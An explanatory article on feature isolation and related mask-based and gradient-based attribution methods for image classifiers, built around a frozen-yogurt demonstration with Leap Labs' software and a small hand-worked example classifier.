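# Feature isolation: finding which parts of an image drive a classifier's prediction

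## What is feature isolation, and what did it show about the frozen-yogurt picture?

Feature isolation is a method for marking the parts of a picture that an image classifier uses as support for a given class, such as "frozen yogurt". The name comes from the company Leap Labs, which in 2023 released a software package for inspecting image classifiers. Feature isolation is one of many similar methods, most with other names, in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs.

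Image classifiers need explaining because nobody writes down the rules they follow. A classifier is a neural network, which calculates its answer using many adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program gives the network labelled pictures, measures its error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After enough rounds, the network usually labels new pictures correctly too, but it may rely on any property of the pictures that led to right answers in training. Umar Jamil, who makes teaching videos about machine learning, gives the example of a self-driving car in *ML Interpretability* (May 2024). If the car's model has learned to recognise people by the colour of their clothes, it may miss a pedestrian dressed unlike anyone in its training pictures. Its accuracy on a test set would not reveal this problem unless the set happened to include such a pedestrian.

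### From a picture to a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class the classifier can choose. These numbers are the logits: raw scores, which may be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A network with a thousand classes produces a thousand logits for every picture. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

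p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and n is the number of classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction.

The exponential turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. For example, a class whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable. The division makes every probability depend on every logit, so a class's probability can change even when its own logit doesn't, because another class's logit changed.

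A figure of 98% means that the exponential of the winning logit is 49 times the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The classifier may or may not be right about 98 of every 100 pictures to which it gives that figure, and the only way to find out is to count how many it gets right.

### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation of a classifier describes why the model gave one picture its label, while a global explanation describes what the model has learned about a class across all the pictures it could be given. Neither can replace the other, because someone who knows which part of one photograph mattered still does not know how the classifier handles photographs without that part, and a good general description of the model's "frozen yogurt" class does not identify which part of a given photograph led to that label.

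An attribution method is any procedure that assigns parts of an input a share in one particular output of a model, so the explanations it gives are local. For images, the parts are pixels or patches, and researchers usually draw the result over the picture as a heat map, called a saliency map. The output is normally the score of a single class, the target class, which the user chooses and which need not be the class the classifier predicted. For example, a user can ask which parts of a picture of frozen yogurt support the class "waffles", and the method will return a map even if the classifier gives waffles almost no chance.

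Feature isolation uses a mask, a grid of numbers that set how much of each pixel stays visible, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (unchanged). The software adjusts the mask in many small steps for one target class, then returns a picture called the isolation map for that image and class.

### The demonstration

The best-known demonstration of feature isolation takes up about a minute and a half of Jamil's video, released on 21 May 2024. Jamil tells viewers that Leap Labs, whose software he demonstrates, sponsored the video. The results below are as he reports them.

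The classifier sorts pictures of food into classes such as ice cream, hamburger, pancakes and waffles. Jamil gives it a picture of frozen yogurt with berries on top, and it predicts "frozen yogurt" with 98% probability. He then looks at three isolation maps of the same picture.

The map for frozen yogurt highlights the part of the picture that looks like frozen yogurt. The map for ice cream, which the classifier gives only a low probability, highlights similar features. Jamil attributes this to entanglement, Leap Labs' word for two classes sharing features inside a model. He had already said he would expect entanglement between these classes because the foods look very similar to him too. The third map, for waffles, which the classifier gives a very low probability, highlights the berries. Jamil suggests that waffles in the training pictures probably had berries on top.

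The frozen yogurt map is reassuring, but a viewer learns the least from it, because a procedure that ignored the classifier and outlined the main object in the picture would have marked the same area. The waffle map is harder to explain this way, since such a procedure would have marked the yogurt again. Instead, the map marked a small part of the picture that few people would connect with waffles until they remembered how cafés serve them. This gives some reason to think that the maps depend on the target class and, through it, on the model.

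Still, the evidence is thin. Jamil shows only one picture and never covers the berries to see whether the waffle score drops. He describes the scores for ice cream and waffles only as low and very low, without giving figures. He doesn't name the classifier or its training data, so his remark about waffles and berries remains a guess. The picture also comes from a sponsor's showcase, which is unlikely to include examples that came out badly.

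The same video includes a second example, from a Leap Labs tutorial, of a classifier with two classes, "tank" and "no tank". The classifier gives a picture of a tank 98% for "tank", but the tank is white in the isolation map, which means the classifier does not use it. The coloured parts, which it does use, are the sky and perhaps the ground. After further training on more varied pictures of tanks, the new model also gives 98%, but its map highlights the tank, as a person would hope.

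### The package behind it

Jamil used the *Leap Interpretability Engine*, which Leap Labs distributes as a Python package called leap-ie. According to its documentation, feature isolation finds "which features in the input the model is using to make its prediction". Leap Labs also writes there that the tool shows which features a model "thinks belong to each class".

These two descriptions differ, and only the second covers all three maps. The classifier in the demonstration predicted frozen yogurt, not waffles, so the waffle map cannot show which parts of the image it used to make that prediction. Restated without the verb "thinks", the second description is that an isolation map marks the parts of the image that the classifier uses as support for a chosen class, whether or not it predicted that class.

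Leap Labs lists two uses for feature isolation. The first is to explain an individual prediction on an ordinary input image, which the company likens to saliency mapping. The second is to explain entanglement, using a prototype, which is an image that the engine generates from the model alone to maximise the score of one class. Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed prototype generation at Leap Labs, describe it in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) as adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until the logit of the class is as high as possible. Leap Labs calls this a global method because it needs no photograph. In the company's example, the "cat" and "dog" classes of an animal classifier will probably share at least the feature of fur. If the user isolates the features for "dog" on a prototype of "cat", the map should highlight whatever the two classes have in common,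 and the user can judge whether that is fur or something less sensible.

The user may name the target classes. Otherwise, the engine makes maps for the three most probable classes, or for both classes if the model has only two. An early release of Leap Labs' *Leap Interpretability Engine*, from September 2023, already had the same definition and default. The three maps in the yogurt demonstration seem to come from that default, although Jamil does not mention the setting. If so, the engine made a map for waffles because they were the third most probable class, and nobody had to suspect that the classifier linked berries with waffles to discover it.

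The engine accepts only image classifiers written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and they must return logits rather than probabilities. It is closed software in practice, because Leap Labs supplies prebuilt files for particular operating systems and Python versions, with no source distribution, and users need a key from the company's web application to run it.

Leap Labs released forty versions of *leap-ie* in nine months, 33 of them before the end of 2023, and withdrew five. piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi computer, dates the first version to 7 September 2023 and the last, 0.3.2, to 4 June 2024, two weeks after Jamil's video. In October 2026, version 0.3.2 was still the newest on the Python Package Index, the public site from which users install the package.

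By then the company had moved on to other work. According to the Leap Labs careers page, its co-founder and chief executive, Jessica Rumbelow, was building AI systems for pathology in 2019 when she began to wonder what her models had learned, and existing interpretability methods disappointed her. The package's documentation includes a pathology example, in which a cancer classifier relies on laboratory markings on the slides when it should use the shape of the cells. In the launch post, *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, the founders described a for-profit company, incorporated in the United States, that aimed to expose the weaknesses of powerful and opaque systems. They also called AI for scientific progress "an important side quest".

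What began as a side project is now Leap Labs' main business. In July 2025 the company published *The Discovery Engine* (2025), which describes an automated system that trains a model on a dataset and then uses interpretability techniques to extract the patterns the model has found. Leap Labs now offers this as Disco, which takes tables with one row per observation. As of May 2026, its documentation listed images among the unsupported inputs. Interpretability is still central to the product, but its purpose has changed from checking the model to learning about the data. The package for feature isolation on images has not been updated since mid-2024, and it works only while Leap Labs continues to issue and accept keys. The idea does not depend on the company, since others had published closely related ideas years earlier.

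### Food-101

Jamil mentions frozen yogurt, ice cream, waffles, hamburgers and pancakes, which are all classes in Food-101, a public collection of food photographs that Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool published in 2014. His classifier may have learned from this collection, but a match of five common foods is not enough to establish it. Food-101 still gives an idea of how well classifiers of this kind work and what they learn incidentally.

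The collection holds 101,000 images in 101 classes, with 750 training images and 250 test images per class. Members of the public took the photographs, so lighting, framing and background vary as they do in real life. Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool deliberately left the training images uncleaned, so a classifier trained on them will have seen some foods labeled as other foods.

In October 2025, Li, Liang and colleagues compared six models on the test images in *ARANet*. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the most probable class is the right one, ranged from 87.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, to 90.0% for their own model. Even good models of this type therefore get about one picture in ten wrong, and a single "98%" on the screen does not guarantee that the prediction is right.

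Li and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 ranked the right class among its five most probable for 97.3% of test pictures. Its top prediction was wrong for about 13 of every 100 pictures, and in about ten of those 13 the right class ranked second to fifth. This is a fair argument for making maps of the runners-up as well as the winner, since a user may want to know which part of the picture supported the correct answer when a food classifier errs.

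*Vulnerabilities in Food Image Classification*, by Siłkowski, also gives direct evidence that a food classifier can depend on things that are not food. Siłkowski tested a popular public model that was trained on Food-101 and reached 89% accuracy. It scored 92% on 303 pictures that Siłkowski collected elsewhere, mostly from Wikipedia and well-produced articles. Siłkowski then altered 1,010 Food-101 images in 16 ways and recorded how the score of the correct label changed. The model withstood most of the alterations, but turning the picture upside down, removing the colour, or pasting a plate over it lowered the score sharply.

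Pasting a plate into an image adds a new object and covers part of what was there. To separate the two effects, Siłkowski also pasted in a plain black shape with the plate's outline. The black shape did much less harm, so covering part of the image cannot account for the whole effect. The classifier was also using the plate itself as evidence. In one example, the plate changed the prediction from deviled eggs to macaroni and cheese. An isolation map that fell on a plate, a cup or a patch of tablecloth would therefore not prove that the mapping had failed, because the classifier might be using that part of the image.

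### A classifier small enough to check by hand

If a real network's map for waffles falls on the berries, we have no way to look up whether the berries actually supported that class. We can check the map for an invented classifier, because we decide what the classifier uses. The example below imitates the demonstration, but its numbers are made up and are not evidence about the network in Jamil's video.

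The picture has four regions: the swirl of yogurt (s), the berries (b), the cup (c) and the table (t). Each letter stands for 1 if the region is visible and for 0 if it is hidden. The classifier has three classes, with these logits:

- frozen yogurt: 1 + 5s + b + c
- ice cream: 1 + 3s
- waffles: −3 + 3b

The table below sets out the same formulas region by region, with the result for the full picture in the last two rows.

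| | Frozen yogurt | Ice cream | Waffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Swirl | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| Berries | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Cup | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, everything visible | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

The softmax formula gives the probabilities. The exponentials of 8, 4 and 0 are about 2,981, 54.6 and 1, which add up to about 3,037. Dividing 2,981 by 3,037 gives 98.2%.

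Anyone can tell from this classifier what a good isolation map should mark. It should mark only the swirl for ice cream and only the berries for waffles. For frozen yogurt, the swirl should dominate. The berries and the cup also contribute a little, but whether a map should include them is less obvious than it seems. The table contributes to no class, so any map that marks it is wrong.

The invented classifier also shows why the difference between logits and probabilities matters for such maps. If someone hides only the swirl, the logit for frozen yogurt falls from 8 to 3 and the one for ice cream from 4 to 1. The logit for waffles stays at 0, since the swirl does not occur in its formula. The probabilities become 84.4% for frozen yogurt, 11.4% for ice cream and 4.2% for waffles. The probability of waffles was 0.03% before, so it has risen more than a hundredfold, only because the other two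 logits fell. Someone who looked only at the probabilities might wrongly conclude that the swirl had been strong evidence against waffles.

Real classifiers are harder to analyze than this one for two reasons. First, their pictures do not come divided into four named regions whose contributions simply add up. Berries might count toward waffles only when they lie next to something brown and square. Second, the formulas treat a hidden region as zero, but in a photograph something has to replace the hidden pixels, and the classifier will respond to the replacement too.

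## How is an isolation map computed?

Leap Labs has not published the formula behind its isolation maps, but the settings it documents match a technique called mask optimisation. A program hides parts of the image, measures how the target class's score changes, and keeps adjusting what it hides until it finds a small region that accounts for most of the score.

A mask with 28 by 28 cells, each either visible or hidden, has 2^784 possible versions (roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros), which is far too many to try. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey of methods that hide parts of an input, describes several that instead let each cell take any value between 0 and 1. The program can then make a cell slightly more or less visible, using calculus to work out which way to change it.

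### The loop

The program repeats five steps, and the classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Blend the picture with a fill, such as grey or blur, in the proportions that the mask sets.
2. Run the classifier on the blend and read off the score of the target class.
3. Calculate the gradient of that score with respect to the mask. This gives one number per cell: how fast the score would rise if the cell became more visible.
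4. Move every cell a little in the direction that serves the goal of the search, keeping its value between 0 and 1.
5. Start again with the new mask, until the program reaches a set number of steps.

The third step takes little compute because backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, calculates the gradients for all cells in one backward pass through the classifier.

The standard formulas come from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Write x₀(u) for the colour of the original picture at pixel u, and m(u) for the value of the mask there. With a constant fill μ₀, such as the average colour, the blend is

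Φ(x₀; m)(u) = m(u) · x₀(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ₀

At m(u) = 0.5, for example, the pixel is an equal mixture of its own colour and the fill. Random noise can replace μ₀. The third option is blur, with the mask setting its strength at each pixel. The blur formula printed in 2017 is reversed, giving the strongest blur at m(u) = 1. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses a consistent formula, in which the blur width is proportional to 1 − m(u). The choice of fill can change the map.

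The program also needs a goal, and Fong and Vedaldi offer two. A deletion search looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

A preservation search looks for the smallest region that keeps the score up when everything else is hidden:

minimise λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here f_c is the score of the target class c, ‖1 − m‖₁ is the total amount the mask hides, and ‖m‖₁ is the total amount it leaves visible. λ sets the penalty per unit of area. The two searches mark different regions in some images.

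An isolation map for the invented yogurt classifier from the previous section can be computed by hand. The classifier's frozen yogurt logit is 1 + 5s + b + c, and the preservation search in this example subtracts 2 points for each visible region. Showing the swirl adds 5 to the logit, for a net gain of 3. The berries and the cup each add 1, for a net loss of 1, and the table adds nothing, for a net loss of 2. Every region starts half visible, at 0.5, and moves at each step by 0.05 times its net gain or loss. After one step, the swirl is at 0.65, the berries and the cup are at 0.45, and the table is at 0.40. The swirl reaches 1 on the fourth step, the table reaches 0 on the fifth, and the berries and the cup reach 0 on the tenth. After that nothing changes, and the map shows only the swirl.

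In a real network, the regions' contributions are not additive, so the gradient changes whenever the mask does, and the search needs hundreds of steps.

### What the size penalty decides

A preservation search needs a penalty on area, because without one it could leave the whole picture visible. The penalty also determines how far the marked region extends. Covert and colleagues formalise this search as choosing the set of regions S that maximises u(S) − λ|S|, where u(S) is the score with only S visible, |S| is the number of regions in S, and λ is the penalty per region. The invented picture has four regions, so there are sixteen possible sets, and the table shows the five that matter.

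| Visible regions | Frozen yogurt logit | Logit minus penalty, λ = 2 | Logit minus penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swirl | 6 | **4** | 5.5 |
| Swirl and berries | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Swirl, berries and cup | 8 | 2 | **6.5** |
| All four | 8 | 0 | 6 |

λ sets how much a region must add to the score to be included in the map. At λ = 2, or any other value between 1 and 5, the best choice is the swirl alone. At λ = 0.5 it is the swirl, the berries and the cup, and above 5 the map is empty. The picture and the classifier are the same in each case, and each map is correct for its value of λ.

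The same λ can also affect classes differently. The swirl adds 3 to the ice cream logit, and the berries add 3 to the waffle logit. At λ = 4, the maps for ice cream and waffles would both be blank, while the frozen yogurt map would still show the swirl. Someone comparing the three might conclude that nothing in the picture supports waffles, even though the berries support waffles more strongly than they support frozen yogurt.

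The effect of a given λ depends on the units of the score. Fong and Vedaldi used the softmax probability, which cannot exceed 1, and set λ to 0.0001. If λ were 0.5 and the score were the invented classifier's probability, even the frozen yogurt map would be empty, because showing the swirl raises that probability only from 50% to 88%.

Real networks behave the same way. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) trained a small network to produce masks for ResNet-18, a standard classifier, and varied the weights on area and smoothness. As they lowered the weights, the mask for a picture of a dog grew from one small patch to a region with more of the dog and some background, and then to one that covered the whole dog. For a picture of an otter, a strong size penalty left about 2% of the pixels, mostly face and fur, and the classifier still gave the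 right label with high confidence. This shows that the classifier can recognize the otter without the rest of its body, but it may still use the body when the whole image is available.

### Masks that exploit flaws in the classifier

A more awkward problem is that the basic search, which follows the gradient, readily finds patterns that never occur in photographs but can drastically change a neural network's output. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, after which the classifier no longer recognised the picture. Another mask should have hidden a pole but put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky instead. Both satisfy the formula, because its only criterion is a lower score, but neither marks what the classifier uses in ordinary pictures.

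They added three restrictions, which turn the deletion search into

minimise λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average over τ of f_c(Φ(x₀ shifted by τ; m))

The middle term is a smoothness penalty, which sums the differences between neighbouring cells, each raised to the power β. Fong and Vedaldi set λ₂ to 0.01 and β to 3. One jump from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the sum, while two jumps of a half add an eighth each, so gradual edges are penalised much less than sharp ones.

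The second restriction is a coarse mask. The program adjusts a grid of 28 by 28 cells, enlarges it eightfold to the size of the picture, and blurs the result. It controls only 784 numbers, compared with 50,176 for a full-size mask, so it can't produce fine swirls. The third restriction is random jitter. At every step, the program shifts the picture relative to the mask by up to three pixels. Hiding a pole works just as well after a small shift, but a pattern that depends on its exact position then has little effect.

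Each search ran on the GoogLeNet classifier for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, with a strong blur as the fill. It started from the smallest disc in the centre of the picture that removed 99% of the score when blurred. This starting point may influence the result, because gradient descent is a local search and photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

To check for remaining artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi turned the finished masks into plain shapes with hard edges and applied them to 5,000 pictures. The shapes lowered the scores quickly whether they were filled with blur, constant colour or noise, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks had found regions that matter, not just artefacts that work with one fill. However, the method did badly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the penalties on size and roughness.

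### Fixing the area

In 2019, Fong and colleagues criticised their own 2017 formula because it adds a score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks.

Their alternative is the extremal perturbation. The user fixes the share a of the picture that stays visible, and the program looks for the smooth mask of exactly that size with the highest score:

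m_a = the mask of area a that maximises f_c

It repeats the search for several areas and takes the smallest one that reaches a set score f₀:

a* = the smallest a for which f_c(m_a) ≥ f₀

To hold the area constant, the program sorts the mask values from low to high and compares them with an ideal list. For an area of 20%, the list is 80% zeros followed by 20% ones. The objective includes the squared difference between the two lists, multiplied by a very large weight λ. The formula therefore has a λ again, but this one only enforces the area, and its exact value hardly affects which mask is chosen.

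The mask is smooth because of how the program builds it. Each cell of a coarse grid spreads its value over a small disc with soft edges, and each pixel takes the highest value that reaches it. A fully visible cell therefore stays fully visible, whereas ordinary blurring would dim it by averaging it with its neighbours.

Fong and colleagues used six mask areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, with 1,600 steps for each, and required the mask to match the logit of the whole picture. For one picture of a porcupine, a mask showing about 15% of the image scored higher than the full image. Larger masks always scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the area a*, for 98.45% of the pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Evidence for a class therefore usually accumulates as more of the picture becomes visible.

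The search can miss the smallest mask that reaches the set score, because it tries only six areas and gradient steps can miss the best mask for any of them. Fong and colleagues conclude that no mask smaller than a* can reach that score, but this would follow only from a perfect search. If the search returns 20%, the best mask it found at 10% did not reach the score, but the smallest mask that does may cover between 10% and 20% of the image, or even less than 10%.

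Fixing the area also leaves one choice to the user, the score f₀. If the invented classifier must reach its full frozen yogurt logit of 8, the region includes the swirl, the berries and the cup. If 6 is enough, it includes only the swirl. These are the same two maps that λ = 0.5 and λ = 2 produced, but a reader can understand and test "the smallest region that reproduces the full score", unlike "the region at λ = 0.5". If the required logit is 7, the region must include the swirl and either the berries or the cup, and the formula doesn't favour either one.

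### Newer searches

*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) keeps the loop but replaces the grid with a small neural network that calculates the mask from pixel coordinates and the desired area. A second version produces several non-overlapping masks for one picture, which is useful when there is more than one answer, as with the berries and the cup.

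Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, reduce the mask to a single closed outline around a movable centre. A few numbers describe the outline, so scattered specks are impossible, but the method handles long, thin objects badly. They call the weight on area "a user preference" but usually let the program adjust it, lowering it whenever the visible part no longer represents the picture well. Their search compares the network's internal summary of the masked picture with that of the original. It has no target class, so it could not produce separate maps for frozen yogurt and waffles.

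SEAMS, a method from July 2026, does allow a target class (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026, *What Pixels Are Enough?*). Earlier preservation searches maximise the score, which may raise it above that of the original picture, as with the porcupine. SEAMS instead looks for a mask that keeps the output close to its original value. It minimises the squared difference between the masked and original outputs, plus 2α, where α is a budget for the visible share of the picture. The budget starts at 25%, and SEAMS adjusts it along with the mask. Because all pixels share this budget, raising one pixel's mask value lowers the rest, and the finished mask is almost entirely ones and zeros.

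Trędowicz and colleagues tested a picture similar to the yogurt demonstration, an ice-cream sundae that the classifier scored as 47% "ice cream" and 44% "chocolate sauce". They ran the search once for each class and changed nothing else. The mask for "ice cream" fell on the white scoop and the mask for "chocolate sauce" fell on the brown sauce, with each mask limited to less than 2% of the picture.

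They also measured how much the result depends on chance by repeating the search with five random seeds and dividing the area that two masks shared by the total area they covered. For class probabilities on one network, this overlap averaged 0.62, so on average more than a third of the area covered by two masks of the same image was in only one of them. Masks from two different networks overlapped by only 0.13, so the choice of network affects the result far more than the seed does.

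A search of 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per picture on a consumer graphics card, and more steps do not always give a better map. In a separate test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that the method ranked highest and estimated the rest from their surroundings. The probability that the classifier gave the target class fell from 79.6% with a 50-step search to 73.1% with a 500-step search, because longer searches produce sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels.

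### Networks trained to output the mask

At forty seconds per photograph, the search is too slow for a hundred thousand photographs. A faster approach is to train a second network that takes a picture and returns a mask immediately. Dabkowski and Gal introduced this approach in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017). They trained a masking network for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 ImageNet pictures per network. The goal is much the same as in a preservation search, a high class score with a small mask, but training adjusts the masking network's weights so that its masks do well across all the training pictures.

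The masks for AlexNet, the weakest of the three classifiers, were somewhat larger, possibly because it needs more evidence to recognise an object. The masking network can also use the classifier's own calculations. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) gives it the outputs of five internal stages of the classifier. Training still includes penalties on mask size and roughness because a masking network, like a single search, can arrive at a useless solution, such as one mask that covers everything.

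In *What you see is what you classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a network that returns masks for all classes in a single pass, which takes less than a second and doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. With such a network, computing maps for frozen yogurt, ice cream and waffles would take no more computation than computing a map for just one of them.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), the fastest recent example, avoids the question of size by training a network to rank pixels by importance. Training removes or reveals regions in that order and rewards the network when the class probability falls quickly as regions are removed or rises quickly as they are revealed. The trained network takes 0.016 seconds per image. On a vision transformer, its insertion score (the average class probability as pixels reappear from most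 to least important) was 0.611, the same as that of a method that optimises the order separately for each image and takes 13.6 seconds. Three extra adjustment steps per image raised the score to 0.649 and the time to about half a second.

The masking network is fast, but it must be trained again for every new classifier, and the training needs suitable pictures. A more serious concern, raised in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, is that the masking network is itself a model whose validity someone must check. For example, the network of Schinagl and colleagues builds on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model that already represents objects well. Its maps follow the outlines of objects closely, but this may partly reflect how DINOv3 represents objects rather than what the classifier uses. A direct search doesn't draw on a second model in this way,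 although its own settings affect the result.

### What Leap Labs documents

The engine's package documentation describes an "isolation mask" and several settings that control it. The table separates what Leap Labs states from what is still unknown.

| Part of the search | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the mask | A rate of 0.05 per step | Which update rule uses the rate |
| Smoothness | A penalty on high-frequency patterns in the mask, with weight 1 | The formula |
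| Length | A limit of 1,500 steps in one place and 1,000 in another | Whether a search can stop early |
| Random changes | Random shifts and distortions "to guard against adversarial noise" | Whether they apply to isolation or only to prototypes |
| Score | The classifier must return logits | Whether the engine converts them to probabilities |
| Goal | Nothing | Deletion, preservation or both |
| Size | Nothing | A penalty, a fixed area or neither |
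| Fill | Nothing | Grey, blur, black or something else |

The engine very probably optimises the mask directly, since the mask changes step by step at a set rate, under a penalty on fine patterns. The penalty has the same purpose as Fong and Vedaldi's smoothness term, and the random distortions resemble a stronger form of their jitter. The documented steps also make it unlikely that the engine uses a network trained to output masks. There are probably two step limits because Leap Labs gave 1,000 as the default in an early release, and the later page seems to have kept that figure in one of its lists. The rate and the smoothness weight stayed the same between the two releases.

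One listed option, "use_hipe", does not fit this account. It is off by default, and the documentation does not explain it. The name probably refers to hierarchical perturbation, a method that finds important regions without optimising a mask.

The missing information about size matters most for interpreting the yogurt maps. These maps mark only part of the picture, so something must keep the region small. A size penalty is the obvious candidate, but the search could also start with everything hidden and reveal only what raises the score. On the invented classifier, such a search for waffles would reveal the berries and stop, even without a penalty. In a real network, almost every pixel has some effect on the score, so the result would depend heavily on when the search ended.

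Leap Labs advises users to raise the step limit if their isolations look indistinct. In the small example, with λ = 0.5 and the same start and step size as before, the berries and the cup are at 0.75 after ten steps and the table is at 0.25. All three need twenty steps to reach their final values of 1 and 0. A faint patch on a map may therefore mean either that the evidence is weak or that the search ended too soon.

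Jamil's frozen yogurt map highlights the yogurt and leaves out the berries for every λ between 1 and 5, even though the berries also support the frozen yogurt prediction in the invented classifier. Their absence from the map therefore doesn't show that they play no part in the prediction.

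## How do other attribution methods find the important regions, and do they agree?

Mask optimisation searches for one region that accounts for most of a classifier's score. Most other attribution methods instead give each pixel or patch an importance value. Some calculate this value by hiding parts of the image and recording the classifier's output, so they work on any classifier, even one available only as a web service. Others calculate it from gradients, which requires access to the network itself.

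### Methods that need only the classifier's output

The simplest method is sliding occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball.

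An occlusion map adds up these drops. In the version in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), every pixel under the square receives 1 − p′/p, where p is the original probability and p′ is the probability with the square in place. The program then scales the map to sum to one.

Occlusion recovers the exact numbers in the invented yogurt classifier's formula. Hiding the swirl, the berries, the cup and the table in turn lowers the frozen yogurt logit by 5, 1, 1 and 0. In a photograph, however, the user has to guess how large a square to hide. A small square may leave so much of a large object visible that the score hardly moves, and a large square cannot separate small details.

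Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid many places at once, at random. For each mask, their program fills a grid of 7 by 7 cells with zeros and ones in equal proportion, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the picture, and shifts it by a random amount. It then runs the classifier on the masked picture. After 4,000 masks for one network, or 8,000 for another, it averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class with a high score:

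S(u) = [f(x ⊙ M₁) · M₁(u) + … + f(x ⊙ M_N) · M_N(u)] / (N · E[M])

Here x ⊙ M₁ is the picture dimmed by the first mask, M₁(u) is the value of that mask at pixel u, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average mask value. Covert and colleagues show that, if we ignore the masks' soft edges, the result is the mean score of all the pictures in which pixel u stayed visible.

This makes the absolute values in a RISE map easy to misread. Across the sixteen ways of showing and hiding the four regions of the yogurt picture, the frozen yogurt logit averages 7 when the swirl is visible, 5 when the berries are, 5 when the cup is, and 4.5 when the table is. The table gets 4.5 despite contributing nothing, because the other regions are each visible half the time, so only the differences between regions are informative. Chance also adds noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show several maps with specks in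 the background, which they attribute partly to using only a sample of the possible masks.

### Methods that use gradients

A gradient can replace all these trials with one calculation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel and used its size as the saliency:

M(u) = the largest |∂S_c/∂x(u)| among the three colour channels

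Computing the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel takes a single backward pass. The pixels with the highest values are those where a small change would affect the score most. This measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to it. In the invented classifier, the gradient of the waffle logit with respect to the berries is 3 even for a picture with no berries.

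Gradients can also give no credit to an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

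Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradients along a straight path from a baseline picture x′, such as a black one, to the actual picture x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which is the whole output. For any network, the credits of all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations, and the user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the credits with this difference.

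Sundararajan and colleagues derived this formula from a list of properties that an attribution should have, and other lists lead to it too. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each of these proofs fixes the family of methods and the path in advance. Suppose a network returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller all along the straight path. A rule from economics adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. It gives each input half the credit, because the output rises only when the last input is added, and each input is last in half the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

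Grad-CAM uses gradients in a different place. A convolutional network, long the standard type for images, turns the picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map A_k in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class's logit y_c with respect to it. They add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

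α_k = average over all positions of ∂y_c/∂A_k

L_c = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

If one feature map marked smooth white surfaces and another marked berries, and the classifier relied on berries to predict "waffle", Grad-CAM would give the berry map a large weight and the other a weight near zero. The heat map would then highlight the berries. It would be coarse, because the last convolutional layer of the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper has only 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input image. But Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

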